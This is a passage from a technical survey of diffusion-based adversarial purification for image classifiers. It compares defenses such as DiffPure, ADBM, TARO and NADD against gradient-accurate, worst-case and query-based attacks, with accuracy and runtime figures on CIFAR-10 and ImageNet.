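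Li and colleagues made the perturbations by running three steps of PGD through the purifier and a fixed classifier. They kept the time and the noise draw constant within each training step to avoid averaging over random draws. Training started from an existing diffusion model and took 30,000 steps, about a tenth as many as the original training. The purifier also worked with classifiers other than the one used to make the perturbations.

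Li and colleagues prove that if ADBM's training loss fell to zero, one large reverse step would restore the clean image exactly. The loss can't reach zero in practice, because different clean images can produce the same noisy one. The loss also averages over perturbations made during training, and an attacker can look for others. In Li and colleagues' own tests, ADBM was on average 4.4 percentage points more robust than DiffPure.

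Liu and colleagues' adversarial denoising diffusion training (ADDT) alternates between searching for a perturbation that makes a fixed classifier mislabel the denoised image and training the diffusion model to remove that perturbation. An ℓ∞ attack pushes many values to the maximum allowed change, so its perturbation looks unlike the Gaussian noise that diffusion models are normally trained on. ADDT therefore replaces the values with random Gaussian ones in the same rank order, so the largest change stays the largest.

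Both methods give up some of DiffPure's independence, since they need a classifier and a particular attack during training.

### Optimizing the image directly

Another group of purifiers optimizes the image directly. Starting from the input, the purifier repeatedly adds noise to a copy of the current image, denoises the copy, and moves the current image a small step toward the result. ScoreOpt works roughly this way. The aim is to find an image that is probable under the diffusion model and, in some versions, close to the input.

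AAOpt, short for adversary-aware optimization, adds a second model that has learned what perturbations look like. It minimizes

−log p(x) − λ · log p_pert(x − x_adv)

where x_adv is the input and λ sets the weight of the second term. That term favors corrections that resemble typical perturbations. Removing a faint pattern costs little, while removing a car's wheel costs a lot. Learning p_pert requires generated adversarial examples, so the defense may work less well against attacks that leave different patterns.

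Wesego and Rooshenas (2026), in *TARO*, object that these methods use only one noise level at each update. A denoiser working at low noise keeps detail but may also keep the perturbation. At high noise it suppresses more of the perturbation but blurs the features that identify the class. Temporal adversarial rectification optimization (TARO) combines the two. In its two-level version, each iteration has four parts:

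1. Take a noise level t from a schedule that falls from 0.25 to 0 during the run.
2. Add noise to the current image at level t and denoise it, which gives the fine estimate u_f. Do the same from the current image at the higher level √(2t), which gives the coarse estimate u_c.
3. Compute the target, u_c + γ(u_f − u_c).
4. Move the current image a small step toward the target.

In the main CIFAR-10 tests, TARO repeated this 20 times. At t = 0.25, the fine noise has a standard deviation of about 32 levels out of 255 and the coarse noise about 90. The ratio of coarse to fine noise grows as t falls and is ten at t = 0.02.

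The setting γ controls how much fine detail the target contains. At γ = 0, the target is the coarse estimate, and at γ = 1, it is the fine one. Values between 0 and 1 mix the two, and values above 1 exaggerate the detail that the fine estimate has and the coarse one lacks.

This exaggeration can restore an edge. Suppose the true value of a pixel at an edge is 155, the fine estimate is 150 and the coarse one is 140. With γ = 1.5, the target is 140 + 1.5 × 10 = 155. But γ also amplifies what remains of an attack. If the true value of a pixel in a smooth area is 120, the fine estimate is 124 and the coarse one is 121, the target is 125.5, which is farther from the true value than either estimate.

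Wesego and Rooshenas split the expected squared error of the target into a systematic part and a random part:

‖b_c + γ(b_f − b_c)‖² + E‖ξ_c + γ(ξ_f − ξ_c)‖²

Here b_f and b_c are the average errors of the two estimates, and ξ_f and ξ_c are their random errors. If the coarse estimate has twice the average error of the fine one, in the same direction, γ = 2 removes the average error. But if the random errors are independent and equally large, their contribution is five times what it is at γ = 1. At γ = 1.5, the average error is half that of the fine estimate, and the contribution of the random errors is 2.5 times what it is at γ = 1. The analysis assumes that the random errors average to zero, so it describes how γ affects blur and noise better than how it affects errors an attacker chooses.

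Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 82.3% at γ = 0.5, 91.5% at 1, 93.1% at 1.5 and 91.5% at 3. Accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack also peaked at γ = 1.5 but fell much more steeply at higher values. Wesego and Rooshenas used γ = 1.4 in most tests.

They added a penalty for disagreement between the estimates, ‖u_f − u_c‖², which helped mainly against ℓ2 attacks. A three-level version inserts a middle estimate u_m and uses the target u_c + γ(u_m − u_c) + γ²(u_f − u_m), with γ = 1.1. TARO needs no adversarial examples, but it can also replace the single-level diffusion term in AAOpt, which combines the two methods.

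### Much more noise, with a correction

*NADD* starts the reverse process from much noisier images than DiffPure does. With pixels scaled from −1 to 1, its noise has a standard deviation of up to 16, nearly fifty times the corrected figure for DiffPure at t* = 0.1. Almost none of the image is visible at this noise level.

Each reverse step combines the model's usual update with a pull toward a target near the input, in order to recover the content. The target is the input plus a short random displacement whose length is between κ_min and κ_max, so the possible targets form a shell around the input, which *NADD* calls a ring. The purified image should be close enough to the input to keep its class, but not so close that the perturbation comes back. The proof that purified images stay outside the inner limit, κ_min, is weak, because for 38 steps it guarantees this with a probability of only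 about 0.5%.

When the pull stops matters more. The pull weakens as the noise falls, and in the ℓ∞ setting it ends once the noise level reaches 0.585. When the pull continued to the end, the model rebuilt the perturbation and robust accuracy was close to zero, but stopping it earlier reduced clean accuracy. The stopping point therefore seems to play much the same role as t* in DiffPure, since it determines how much the model must fill in without help from the input.

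*NADD* also adds noise during the reverse process, as DiffPure's random steps do. A moderate amount improved robustness, but clean accuracy fell as the amount increased.

### Clean accuracy and running time

All of these purifiers cause the classifier to misclassify some clean images that it gets right on its own. The table shows clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from two comparisons that used different classifiers, so the drops in accuracy are comparable only within each comparison.

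| Method | Classifier alone | With purifier | Loss in points | Comparison by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 97.0% | 92.5% | 4.5 | Li and colleagues |
| GDMP | 97.0% | 93.2% | 3.9 | Li and colleagues |
| ScoreOpt | 97.0% | 91.4% | 5.6 | Li and colleagues |
| ADBM | 97.0% | 91.9% | 5.1 | Li and colleagues |
| DiffPure | 94.8% | 91.4% | 3.4 | Wesego and Rooshenas |
| ScoreOpt, "N" version | 94.8% | 94.4% | 0.4 | Wesego and Rooshenas |
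| AAOpt | 94.8% | 91.5% | 3.3 | Wesego and Rooshenas |
| TARO, two levels | 94.8% | 93.4% | 1.4 | Wesego and Rooshenas |

Clean accuracy falls more when classes are harder to tell apart. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the two-level TARO lowered clean accuracy from 81.6% to 73.8%. On ImageNet, *NADD* reports a clean accuracy of 76.2%, compared with 71.5% for DiffPure. Nie and colleagues warn that diffusion models are sensitive to color, so DiffPure can't repair color-related corruptions.

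Speed is the larger obstacle to practical use. On an older graphics card, the V100, an ordinary classifier took 0.055 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image, while DiffPure at t* = 0.1 took 10.6 seconds, about 190 times as long. The time grows in proportion to t*. DiffPure took 17.1 seconds for an ImageNet image at t* = 0.15. *NADD* compared several purifiers on a newer card, the H100. One of them, from *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023), purifies each image up to eight times in a row while gradually increasing the noise.

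| Purifier | Runs per image | Steps in total | Seconds per ImageNet image |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 1 | 100 | 4.1 |
| Gradually increasing noise | 1 | 200 | 15.9 |
| Gradually increasing noise | 8 | 620 | 47.0 |
| *NADD* | 1 | 29 | 1.1 |

DiffPure can also take fewer, longer steps, but only with a suitable sampler, the procedure that carries out the reverse process. Li and colleagues compared the samplers DDPM and DDIM on CIFAR-10. With DDPM, which adds fresh noise at every step, cutting the reverse process from 100 steps to 10 lowered clean accuracy from 90.5% to 84.8%, and using a single step lowered it to 17.6%. With DDIM, which adds no noise during the reverse process, clean accuracy was 93.5% with 100 steps and 91.8% with one, and robustness hardly changed. ADBM uses five DDIM steps by default. *Instant Adversarial Purification with Adversarial Consistency Distillation* (2024)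 also aims to reduce the number of steps, using distillation, which trains a model to do in very few steps what a diffusion model does in many.

Optimizing the image can be fast as well. On an A100 card, five iterations of the two-level TARO took 1.38 seconds for a batch of 128 CIFAR-10 images, compared with 1.16 seconds for one version of ScoreOpt and 1.05 for AAOpt. That is about 0.01 seconds per image, but the main tests used 20 iterations and 20 random purifications of each image. If the time grows in proportion to both, the full defense takes about 0.9 seconds per image.

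## Attacks on diffusion purification

When Nie and colleagues introduced DiffPure in 2022, it appeared to beat adversarial training. On CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255, an ordinary classifier with DiffPure kept 70.64% accuracy under AutoAttack, while the best adversarially trained classifier of the same size in their comparison kept 65.24%. On ImageNet at 4/255, three classifiers with DiffPure kept between 40.93% and 44.39%. Over the next three years, attacks with more accurate gradients reduced the CIFAR-10 figure to about 46%, and a stricter way of counting errors reduced it to below 20%.

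### Why the first figures were hard to check

To compute the exact gradient of a purifier, ordinary software keeps the intermediate results of every denoising step in memory. DiffPure takes 100 steps on CIFAR-10, each through a large network. Kang, Song and Li (2023) found in *DiffAttack* that an earlier attack of this kind couldn't handle even 30 steps on a high-end graphics card.

Nie and colleagues computed the gradient with the adjoint method, which solves a second differential equation. The method starts from the purified image and retraces the denoising process backward, so it doesn't have to store the intermediate steps. But the retraced path matches the original only if the numerical solver's errors are very small.

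Randomness adds to the computation an attack needs, because each run of the purifier gives a different gradient and the attacker has to average many of them (EOT). Liu and colleagues needed about seven days on eight graphics cards to attack 1,024 ImageNet images with 200 steps and 20 random draws per step. Most tests therefore use only a few hundred images. With 512 images, a robust accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about two percentage points.

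### More accurate gradients

In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim suspected that the adjoint method was giving the attack inaccurate gradients. They differentiated through a surrogate, the same diffusion process run in fewer, longer steps. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255 and 200 steps of PGD using 20 random draws per step, DiffPure's accuracy was 74.38% with adjoint gradients and 46.84% with surrogate gradients. The accuracy of GDMP, which steers the denoising toward the input image, fell from 75.59% under BPDA to 24.06% with surrogate gradients.

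Lee and Kim also found that AutoAttack, the standard attack for deterministic classifiers, is a poor choice for evaluating diffusion purification. With surrogate gradients, it left DiffPure with 63.60% robust accuracy, about 17 points more than PGD did.

Kang and colleagues computed the exact gradient by rebuilding one denoising step at a time during the backward pass, so memory use hardly grew with the number of steps, even at 1,000. They also worried that the classifier's gradient would vanish or explode on its way back through thousands of layers, so they added a loss that acts at intermediate steps:

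L = L_cls + λ · E[α(t) · d(xₜ, x′ₜ)]

L_cls is the usual classification loss, xₜ is the noisy image at time t in the forward (noising) process, and x′ₜ is the partly denoised image at the same time in the reverse process. The weight α(t) depends on the time. Increasing the distance d between the two images makes the purifier reconstruct the input poorly. The attack also keeps modifying an image after the first misclassification, since one error may be due to chance.

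The attack reduced DiffPure's accuracy from 70.64% to 46.88% on CIFAR-10, and from 40.93–44.39% to 28.13–32.81% on ImageNet. Lee and Kim had reached almost the same CIFAR-10 figure without the extra loss, so the better gradient probably caused most of the drop.

Li and colleagues re-tested DiffPure in 2024 using exact gradients, 200 PGD steps and 20 draws, and measured a robust accuracy of 45.83%. Doubling the draws gave 45.64% and doubling the steps gave 46.16%, so the attack seems to have converged.

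Li and colleagues' results also suggest that randomness contributes less to robustness than earlier tests indicated. When Nie and colleagues made the denoising steps deterministic, robust accuracy fell from 70.64% to 39.86%, a drop of about 31 points. With exact gradients, Li and colleagues measured 45.83% for a sampler that adds noise at each step and 41.21% for one that doesn't, a gap of less than 5 points. Most of the benefit seen in the earlier tests was probably due to their poor gradients.

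### One error in ten tries

Most of these tests purified each finished adversarial example once and checked the label. This estimates how often a single submission fails, but an attacker may be able to resubmit the same image and have it purified with new random noise. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argue in *DiffHammer* that testing a single purification underestimates the risk from resubmission.

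Suppose the system mislabels an image in 10% of runs. The chance that it gets ten independent runs right is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, so the chance of at least one error is 65%. A defense that looks 90% robust in a single run would fail against most attackers who have ten tries. A majority vote over ten runs is much safer at this error rate, because at least six of them would have to go wrong:

| Error rate per run | At least one error in ten runs | At least six errors in ten runs |
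|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | almost never |
| 10% | 65.1% | 0.01% |
| 30% | 97.2% | 4.7% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 37.7% |
| 70% | over 99.9% | 85.0% |

Worst-case robustness uses the middle column's rule. If Aᵢⱼ is 1 when run i mislabels image j and 0 otherwise, then for S images

worst-case robustness = 1 − (1/S) · Σⱼ maxᵢ Aᵢⱼ

Ten runs would suit a login system that blocks users after ten failed attempts. A spam filter usually has no such limit, and an attacker with unlimited tries will defeat any randomized defense unless its error rate is practically zero.

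DiffHammer also changes the attack, concentrating on the random purifications of an image that are more vulnerable than others. Wang and colleagues argue that averaging over all purifications can give a useless attack direction. Their attack works within 10 to 30 iterations.

### The argument that attacks steer the diffusion model

The most thorough re-test so far is by Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, which appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. It begins with the theory behind diffusion purification. For an ideal diffusion model, the probability of turning an input x into an output z is proportional to

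p(z) · exp( −α(t*) · ‖z − x‖² / (2(1 − α(t*))) )

Here p(z) is the probability of z among natural images, and the second factor favors outputs close to the input. An unnatural adversarial image has a very low p(z), so an ideal purifier would almost never return one.

But the formula assumes that the network's score, its estimate of the direction toward more probable images, is correct for every input. A trained network makes errors, and an attacker can search for inputs that cause them. Kassis and colleagues argue that an ordinary gradient attack does so automatically. It lowers the average probability of the correct label y over N purifications:

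(1/N) · Σₙ M_y(gₙ(x))

M_y is the probability that the classifier assigns to y. By the chain rule, the gradient of the average of M_y passes through the diffusion network at every denoising step. Changing x therefore changes the network's predictions at each step, and the attack can steer the purifier toward images that the classifier mislabels. The theorem expresses this by treating the network's weights as a function of the input, although the stored weights never change.

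The theorem describes what the attack optimizes but not how far an attacker can steer the purifier within a given budget, so it can't be used to predict robust accuracy. Some purified images may also look natural and still exploit a weakness of the classifier. But the argument does lead to the testable claim that an attacker with accurate gradients shouldn't need DiffAttack's extra loss or DiffHammer's selection of vulnerable purifications.

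### Correcting the gradients

Kassis and colleagues found several faults in earlier code and published a toolkit that corrects them.

Standard attack software purified the random copies of an image one after another, which was so slow that testers used few copies and got noisy gradients. The toolkit purifies them in parallel, up to 128 at a time on CIFAR-10. A widely used library for solving differential equations rounds the time values it receives, so the forward and backward passes could call the diffusion network at slightly different times. The toolkit makes these times match. It also records the random noise from the forward pass and reuses it in the backward pass. Reusing the noise hardly affects plain DiffPure, where the noise is only added, but it matters for purifiers whose guidance depends on the noise. DiffHammer's code also implemented Lee and Kim's surrogate incorrectly.

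Attacks on guided purifiers such as GDMP need one more correction. The input affects the output both as the starting point of the process and through the guidance, which pulls each step toward the input. Earlier attacks ignored the effect through the guidance. The guidance is often a gradient, so differentiating through it requires second derivatives, which standard software does not compute by default.

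This omission most distorted tests of MimicDiffusion, which starts from pure noise and uses the input only for guidance. Without second derivatives, the attacker gets no meaningful gradient. MimicDiffusion's reported robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 92.67%. With corrected gradients and 128 purifications per image, Kassis and colleagues measured 2.73% in the worst case and 25.78% under majority vote. The worst-case figure isn't comparable with results for ten purifications, because 128 runs give the attacker many more chances. The majority-vote figure is still poor, because more runs should help a vote.

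### DiffPure and GDMP under corrected attacks

The main tests used 256 CIFAR-10 images, a perturbation budget of 8/255, ten purifications per image and up to 100 attack steps. The table compares three attacks. The standard attack uses exact gradients and no special loss. The third column shows figures that Kassis and colleagues quote from the DiffHammer study for comparison.

| Purifier | Attack | Worst case, DiffHammer study | Worst case, corrected gradients | Majority vote, corrected gradients |
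|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | Standard | 36.91% | 17.19% | 39.45% |
| DiffPure | DiffAttack | 33.79% | 15.63% | 39.45% |
| DiffPure | DiffHammer | 22.66% | 10.16% | 38.28% |
| GDMP | Standard | 31.05% | 7.03% | 16.80% |
| GDMP | DiffAttack | 37.70% | 3.91% | 14.45% |
| GDMP | DiffHammer | 27.54% | 7.81% | 25.39% |

The corrections strengthened every attack. Under majority vote, the specialized attacks were mostly no stronger than the standard one, as Kassis and colleagues had predicted, and DiffHammer was clearly weaker than the standard attack against GDMP. On ImageNet, one classifier defended by DiffPure kept 42.21% accuracy under majority vote against DiffAttack, compared with 32.81% against the standard attack.

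The worst-case results for DiffPure fit the prediction less well. DiffHammer fooled the system on 18 more images than the standard attack. Kassis and colleagues attribute such gaps to chance, but an attack that concentrates on vulnerable purifications should do well when a single error is enough for it to succeed. DiffPure's worst-case robustness in this test is therefore closer to 10% than to 17%.

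On ImageNet, with perturbations of up to 4/255 and eight purifications per image, worst-case robustness under the standard attack ranged from 12.11% to 21.09%, and majority-vote accuracy ranged from 29.69% to 32.83%.

Better gradients account for only part of the drop from 70.64% to 17.19%. Under the older rule, which purifies each finished adversarial image once, DiffPure kept 48.05% accuracy after ten steps of the corrected attack, slightly more than Li and colleagues' 45.83% after 200. Kassis and colleagues compare their 48.05% with an earlier 62.11%, but that figure is for a version of DiffPure that Liu and colleagues had retrained on attacked images. The ordinary version had scored 55.96%.

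The rest of the drop comes largely from how errors are counted. When Kassis and colleagues purified each finished image 20 times and counted any error as a success for the attacker, DiffPure kept 30.86% accuracy. The 17.19% figure comes from a stricter rule, which checks ten purifications at every attack step and stops at the first error. Over 100 steps, an image must be classified correctly in 1,000 random runs to count as robust. Even at an error rate of 0.1% per run, the chance of at least one error in 1,000 runs is 63%. The 17.19% therefore measures accuracy against an attacker who can submit many slightly different versions of an image, rather than a single finished image ten times.

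BPDA looked like a weak attack in earlier one-run tests, where DiffPure kept about 81% accuracy. Under the worst-case rule, accuracy fell to 32.81%, although it was still 72.27% with a majority vote.

### Smooth perturbations

Majority voting kept DiffPure at 39.45%, so Kassis and colleagues looked for perturbations that survive nearly every random draw. They used smooth, low-frequency changes, such as slightly darkening a region.

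The added noise hides smooth and fine changes equally. In DiffPure's CIFAR-10 setting, it has a standard deviation of about 43 levels out of 255 per pixel. Averaged over a block of 16 × 16 pixels, the noise in brightness is only 43/16, or 2.7 levels, so a uniform change of 20 levels remains obvious. A checkerboard pattern of the same strength would be just as clear to anyone looking for it. Smooth changes survive better because of how the diffusion model removes the noise. Natural images almost never contain a faint checkerboard, so the model removes it as noise, but it keeps a darker region because that could be a shadow. This agrees with the Gaussian calculation for DiffPure, in which perturbations survive best along the directions where natural data vary most.

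The attack builds such changes with a chain of filters F, which Kassis and colleagues adapted from a method for removing watermarks. An ordinary blur averages neighboring pixels with the same weights everywhere, but here every pixel has its own weights, which the attack learns. It also learns a direct change δ, which the filters then spread over neighboring pixels:

minimize ℓ(F(x + δ), y) + c · max(LPIPS(x, F(x + δ)) − 0.05, 0)

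The loss ℓ is low when the purified image gets a wrong label. LPIPS measures how different two images look by comparing the features that a trained network extracts from them. When this distance is below 0.05, the second term is zero and the attack minimizes only ℓ.

This left almost nothing of the defense, even with majority voting:

| Purifier | Dataset | Purifications per vote | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
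|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | CIFAR-10 | 128 | 92.19% | 2.73% to 3.13% |
| GDMP | CIFAR-10 | 128 | 92.19% to 93.36% | 0% to 0.39% |
| DiffPure | ImageNet | 8 | 72.54% to 77.34% | 0% |
| GDMP | ImageNet | 8 | 71.88% to 75.00% | 0% to 0.39% |

Putting an adversarially trained classifier behind DiffPure didn't help, as accuracy was 0.78%.

These figures aren't comparable with results at the usual limit of 8/255, because LPIPS doesn't limit how far any single pixel may change. For an operator, though, the limit on each pixel matters less than whether an altered image looks suspicious. Kassis and colleagues took the LPIPS threshold of 0.05 from earlier work and show example images, but they did not test whether people notice these changes.

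### How much of the protection is randomness

Liu and colleagues approached the problem from the opposite side and gave the attacker the purifier's random numbers in advance. The purifier then behaves like a fixed function, so any robustness that remains must come from removing or shrinking the perturbation. They used 20 PGD steps and 10 draws against a DiffPure-style purifier with a smaller network, on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

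| Noise the attacker knows | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 47.27% |
| Noise added to the input | 45.41% |
| Noise added during denoising | 35.25% |
| All of it | 16.80% |

About 30 of the 47 points depended on the attacker not knowing the noise. When Liu and colleagues used a sampler that adds no noise during denoising, an attacker who knew only the initial noise could remove nearly all the robustness. This is the main evidence for their view that randomness protects the system more than removing perturbations does.

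The randomness still offers some protection because an operator can draw fresh noise for every input, but an attacker can weaken that protection by resubmitting the same input repeatedly.

Liu and colleagues also attacked 128 known noise draws at once with a single gradient step. The loss rose much less than when they attacked one draw, which they took as evidence that no single direction works for all draws. The results in *DiffBreak* limit that conclusion. Within the usual perturbation budget, a longer attack defeated a majority vote over ten random purifications on about 60% of images, and smooth perturbations defeated a vote over 128 purifications on nearly all of them.

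Liu and colleagues retrained the diffusion model on attacked images, which raised robustness whether or not the attacker knew the noise. Under a PGD attack with 200 steps and 20 draws, accuracy was 48.93% for DiffPure and 55.76% for the retrained version. Both were about seven points higher under a shorter attack with 20 steps and 10 draws. On ImageNet, retraining raised accuracy under the longer attack only from 35.31% to 35.83%.

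### The defenders' reply

Wesego and Rooshenas accept much of this criticism but argue that it applies to purifiers that run the diffusion process once, like DiffPure, and less to those that optimize the image. In 2026 they tested TARO, which combines coarse and fine denoising estimates, on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, both alone and together with AAOpt, their earlier method that also models typical perturbations:

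| Attack | Images | TARO | AAOpt | TARO with AAOpt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, approximate gradient | 512 per trial | 88.27% | 85.12% | 86.91% |
| AutoAttack, gradient through every step | 128 | 71.09% | 85.54% | 87.50% |
| DiffBreak's smooth attack, no pixel limit | 64 per trial | not reported | 85.41% | 90.10% |

A version of DiffPure scored 0% under the same smooth attack. If the combined method's 90.10% is confirmed, it would be the strongest evidence that purification can defend against smooth perturbations.

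These results may overstate TARO's robustness. The PGD attack in the first row took only 20 steps and approximated the purifier's gradient with a single step. When AutoAttack differentiated through the whole process, TARO alone lost 17 points, even though AutoAttack had been the weaker attack on DiffPure in Lee and Kim's tests. TARO also did worse under the ℓ2 budget of 0.5, keeping 69.21%. Changing every pixel by the full 8/255 gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 size of 1.74, more than three times that budget. Wesego and Rooshenas attribute the result to the smoother, more widely spread changes that ℓ2 attacks make, and a penalty on disagreement between the two estimates raised accuracy to 88.99%. But the smaller budget may also have done more damage because the ℓ∞ attack failed to find the most damaging perturbations.

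Both teams attacked ScoreOpt, an older purifier that also optimizes the image. Its accuracy was 74.22% in Wesego and Rooshenas' test with AutoAttack, but only 13.28% under Li and colleagues' 200 steps of PGD at the same budget. Different classifiers and settings may explain part of the 61-point gap, but its size suggests that TARO needs a test with long PGD runs and full gradients. Wesego and Rooshenas report neither such a test nor a worst-case figure.

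They do give a clear warning about how such tests go wrong. A purifier of this kind updates the image z by following the gradient of an inner loss:

zₜ₊₁ = zₜ − η · ∇L(zₜ)

If the input changes slightly, zₜ changes and so does the gradient in the update. The correct derivative of one step is therefore

I − η · ∇²L(zₜ)

Here I is the identity matrix, and ∇²L contains the second derivatives of the inner loss. By default, PyTorch returns the inner gradient as a constant, which drops the second term. The attack then treats the whole loop as the identity, as BPDA does, even if the tester believes the gradient is exact. Suppose η is 0.1 and the second derivative along some direction is 9. Each step shrinks a change in that direction to 10% of its size, but the faulty gradient treats the change as if it were left unchanged. The attacker wastes the budget on changes that the purifier mostly removes.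 Averaging over more random draws doesn't help, because every draw has the same fault.

Wesego and Rooshenas found this error in the evaluation of CLIPure, a purifier that optimizes images using CLIP. Restoring the second derivatives reduced the robust accuracies of its two versions on CIFAR-10 from the reported 91.1% and 88.0% to 0%.

TARO could also hide part of the gradient from an attacker because it treats its target as fixed during each update. Without that shortcut, accuracy under the PGD attack was 86.51% instead of 88.27%, so the shortcut accounts for little of the result. However, this check used the same approximate gradient.

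### Comparison with adversarial training

Adversarial training again outperforms DiffPure on the benchmark where DiffPure first seemed better. Li and colleagues compared both approaches on CIFAR-10 with classifiers of the same size. The adversarially trained classifier, from 2023, had learned from about 50 million diffusion-generated images. They attacked the purifiers with PGD, using 200 steps and 20 draws, and the adversarially trained classifier with AutoAttack. Besides the usual budget, they tested an ℓ1 budget of 12, which limits the sum of absolute changes, and an ℓ2 budget of 1.

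| System | No attack | ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ1, 12 | ℓ2, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 93.25% | 70.72% | 8.48% | 28.98% |
| DiffPure | 92.5% | 42.2% | 44.3% | 60.8% |
| GDMP | 93.16% | 22.07% | 28.71% | 35.74% |
| ADBM | 91.9% | 47.7% | 49.6% | 63.3% |

At 8/255, the adversarially trained classifier leads DiffPure by 28 points and ADBM, Li and colleagues' retrained diffusion model, by 23. The real gap is wider, because DiffPure's figure is for a single run and an attacker can submit the same image again for another chance at an error. Resubmitting doesn't help against the adversarially trained classifier, which is deterministic. That classifier also labels an image in one pass, without denoising.

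The purifiers do better on the other two budgets, where the perturbations are unlike those the classifier was trained on. An operator who doesn't know what form an attack will take may care more about these columns. The results in these columns also come from one run per image, so resubmission would lower the purifiers' figures here too.

Wesego and Rooshenas' 2026 comparison still uses an adversarially trained classifier from 2023 as its strongest baseline, with 72.46% robust accuracy against perturbations of up to 8/255. TARO's 88.56% with a classifier of the same size would put purification ahead again, but it was measured with the short PGD attack, which used approximate gradients.

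In the *DiffBreak* tests on ImageNet, with perturbations of up to 4/255, DiffPure with majority voting kept at most about 33% accuracy. In Räber and colleagues' experiments, the weakest of the top 11 models on the RobustBench leaderboard kept 58.0%. The attacks and classifiers differ, but the gap is large.

Purifiers do better against attackers who can only query the system or who build their perturbations on the bare classifier. Li and colleagues ran three query-based attacks and one attack built on the bare classifier on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, with perturbations of up to 8/255. The best adversarially trained classifier averaged 81.38% accuracy, DiffPure 92.20% and ADBM 93.21%. Kang and colleagues found that DiffPure kept about 83% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under two query-based attacks. But none of these attacks used knowledge of the purifier, whose randomness makes it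 hard for a query-based attacker to tell whether a small change has helped. An attacker who knows about the randomness could average over repeated queries.

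## Attacks that carry over from one denoiser to another

An operator whose denoiser fails against white-box attacks might try to keep it secret. Attackers would then have to build their perturbations without it, and perturbations built against the classifier alone often fail. But an attacker can also build a perturbation against the classifier combined with a public denoiser, and that perturbation may also work against the secret one.

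### What secrecy is worth

In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang and colleagues ran PGD on a standard ResNet-50 classifier, using 500 images from a 2017 competition and a perturbation budget of 4/255. Every attack fooled the undefended classifier. With DiffPure in front of it, the error rate was 6.0%, only slightly above the 4.8% without an attack.

*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* measures how much an attacker gains by knowing the denoiser. An AI agent had to pick a product on 60 rendered shop pages, and the attacker could change one product photo by up to 64/255. With JPEG compression at quality 60, the agent chose correctly on 40.0% of pages when the attacker didn't know about the compression, and on 8.3% when the attack took it into account. Accuracy fell by a similar amount, from 87.5% to 57.5%, with Divide-and-Conquer (DC), a diffusion purifier that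 adds more noise to the regions a network attends to.

An attacker who doesn't know how a system works can try to compensate by submitting images and watching the output. If the system returns only a label, this usually takes thousands of queries. An unknown denoiser makes it harder because it maps many nearby images to the same output, so many queries give the attacker no new information. Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022), in *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, found that a single unknown processing step could make such attacks up to seven times less effective, measured by the size of the perturbation they needed.

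Operators can also limit queries. The operator of a filter for malware or harmful content may suspend an account that keeps submitting inputs the filter flags, and in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, Debenedetti and colleagues (2023) point out that label-only attacks submit many such inputs. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* proposes keeping a history of queries and looking for sequences that seem to belong to an attack, but it also introduces "query blinding", a class of attacks designed to evade such detectors.

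Query-based attacks can succeed even when the attacker has few queries and sees only part of the output. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) fooled Google's commercial image classifier under both limits. Systems that return more than a label are even easier to attack. *VisualJevBench* (2026) needed only 7.2 queries per image on average to attack models whose output includes probabilities, scores or boxes around objects. The benchmark also tested JPEG compression, median filtering, resizing and color quantization on images that had already fooled the models. Median filtering stopped the largest share of these attacks on average, but it turned 13.89% of correct box decisions into wrong ones.

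### Identifying a secret denoiser

A few dozen queries can be enough to find out which common processing step a system uses. Sitawarin and colleagues' method works by guessing and checking:

1. Find two images that get different labels although they differ in only one pixel, by 1/255. This takes about 40 queries. Both images lie so close to the decision boundary that almost any further change can flip a label.
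2. Guess a processing step, such as JPEG at quality 80, and alter both images in a way that this step would completely undo.
3. Submit the altered images. If the guess is right, both labels stay the same. If it is wrong, at least one will probably change.

On models hosted by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the method needed an average of 70 queries to identify a JPEG quality between 50 and 100, and 52 to identify a crop. Identifying an arbitrary resizing operation took 632 queries, but only 49 when the attacker considered just the common ones. Under Carlini and colleagues' 2019 guide, a defender could keep something secret only if nobody could extract it by querying the system, so these preprocessing steps do not qualify.

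Knowing the processing step restored much or all of the attack's strength. The table shows the average ℓ2 change that one label-only attack needed to cause any wrong label on ImageNet:

| Processing step | Attacker doesn't know it | Attacker knows it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Rounding to 4 bits | 9.7 | 3.1 |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 9.2 | 1.5 |
| SwinIR, a trained denoiser | 24.4 | 10.5 |
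| Learned codec | 25.1 | 15.8 |

Rounding and JPEG compression made the system easier to fool than the bare classifier when the attacker knew about them. The attacker can probably exploit the jumps at rounding boundaries. With the trained denoiser or the learned codec, the attacker still needed changes about three to four times as large as with no processing.

The method works only if the attacker's guesses include the denoiser in use, which is less likely for a custom purifier than for JPEG. The check would also fail in this form against a random denoiser, because the randomness alone would flip the labels of such a sensitive pair.

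### One attack against eight denoisers

An attacker may not need to identify the denoiser. Wang and colleagues built perturbations through a simple diffusion purifier that adds noise up to t* = 0.15 and removes it in three steps. They ran 40 steps of PGD, averaged the gradient over five random runs at each step, and needed 2.3 minutes per image. They then tested the finished images on eight other denoisers, without queries or further changes. For comparison, they also built perturbations through a mean filter. All the figures in the table are error rates of the same ResNet-50:

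| Denoiser in front of the classifier | No attack | Built on classifier alone | Built through mean filter | Built through diffusion purifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% | 51.4% | 87.6% |
| Mean filter, 5 × 5 | 13.0% | 31.4% | 100% | 94.2% |
| Gaussian filter with added noise | 11.0% | 32.8% | 100% | 96.2% |
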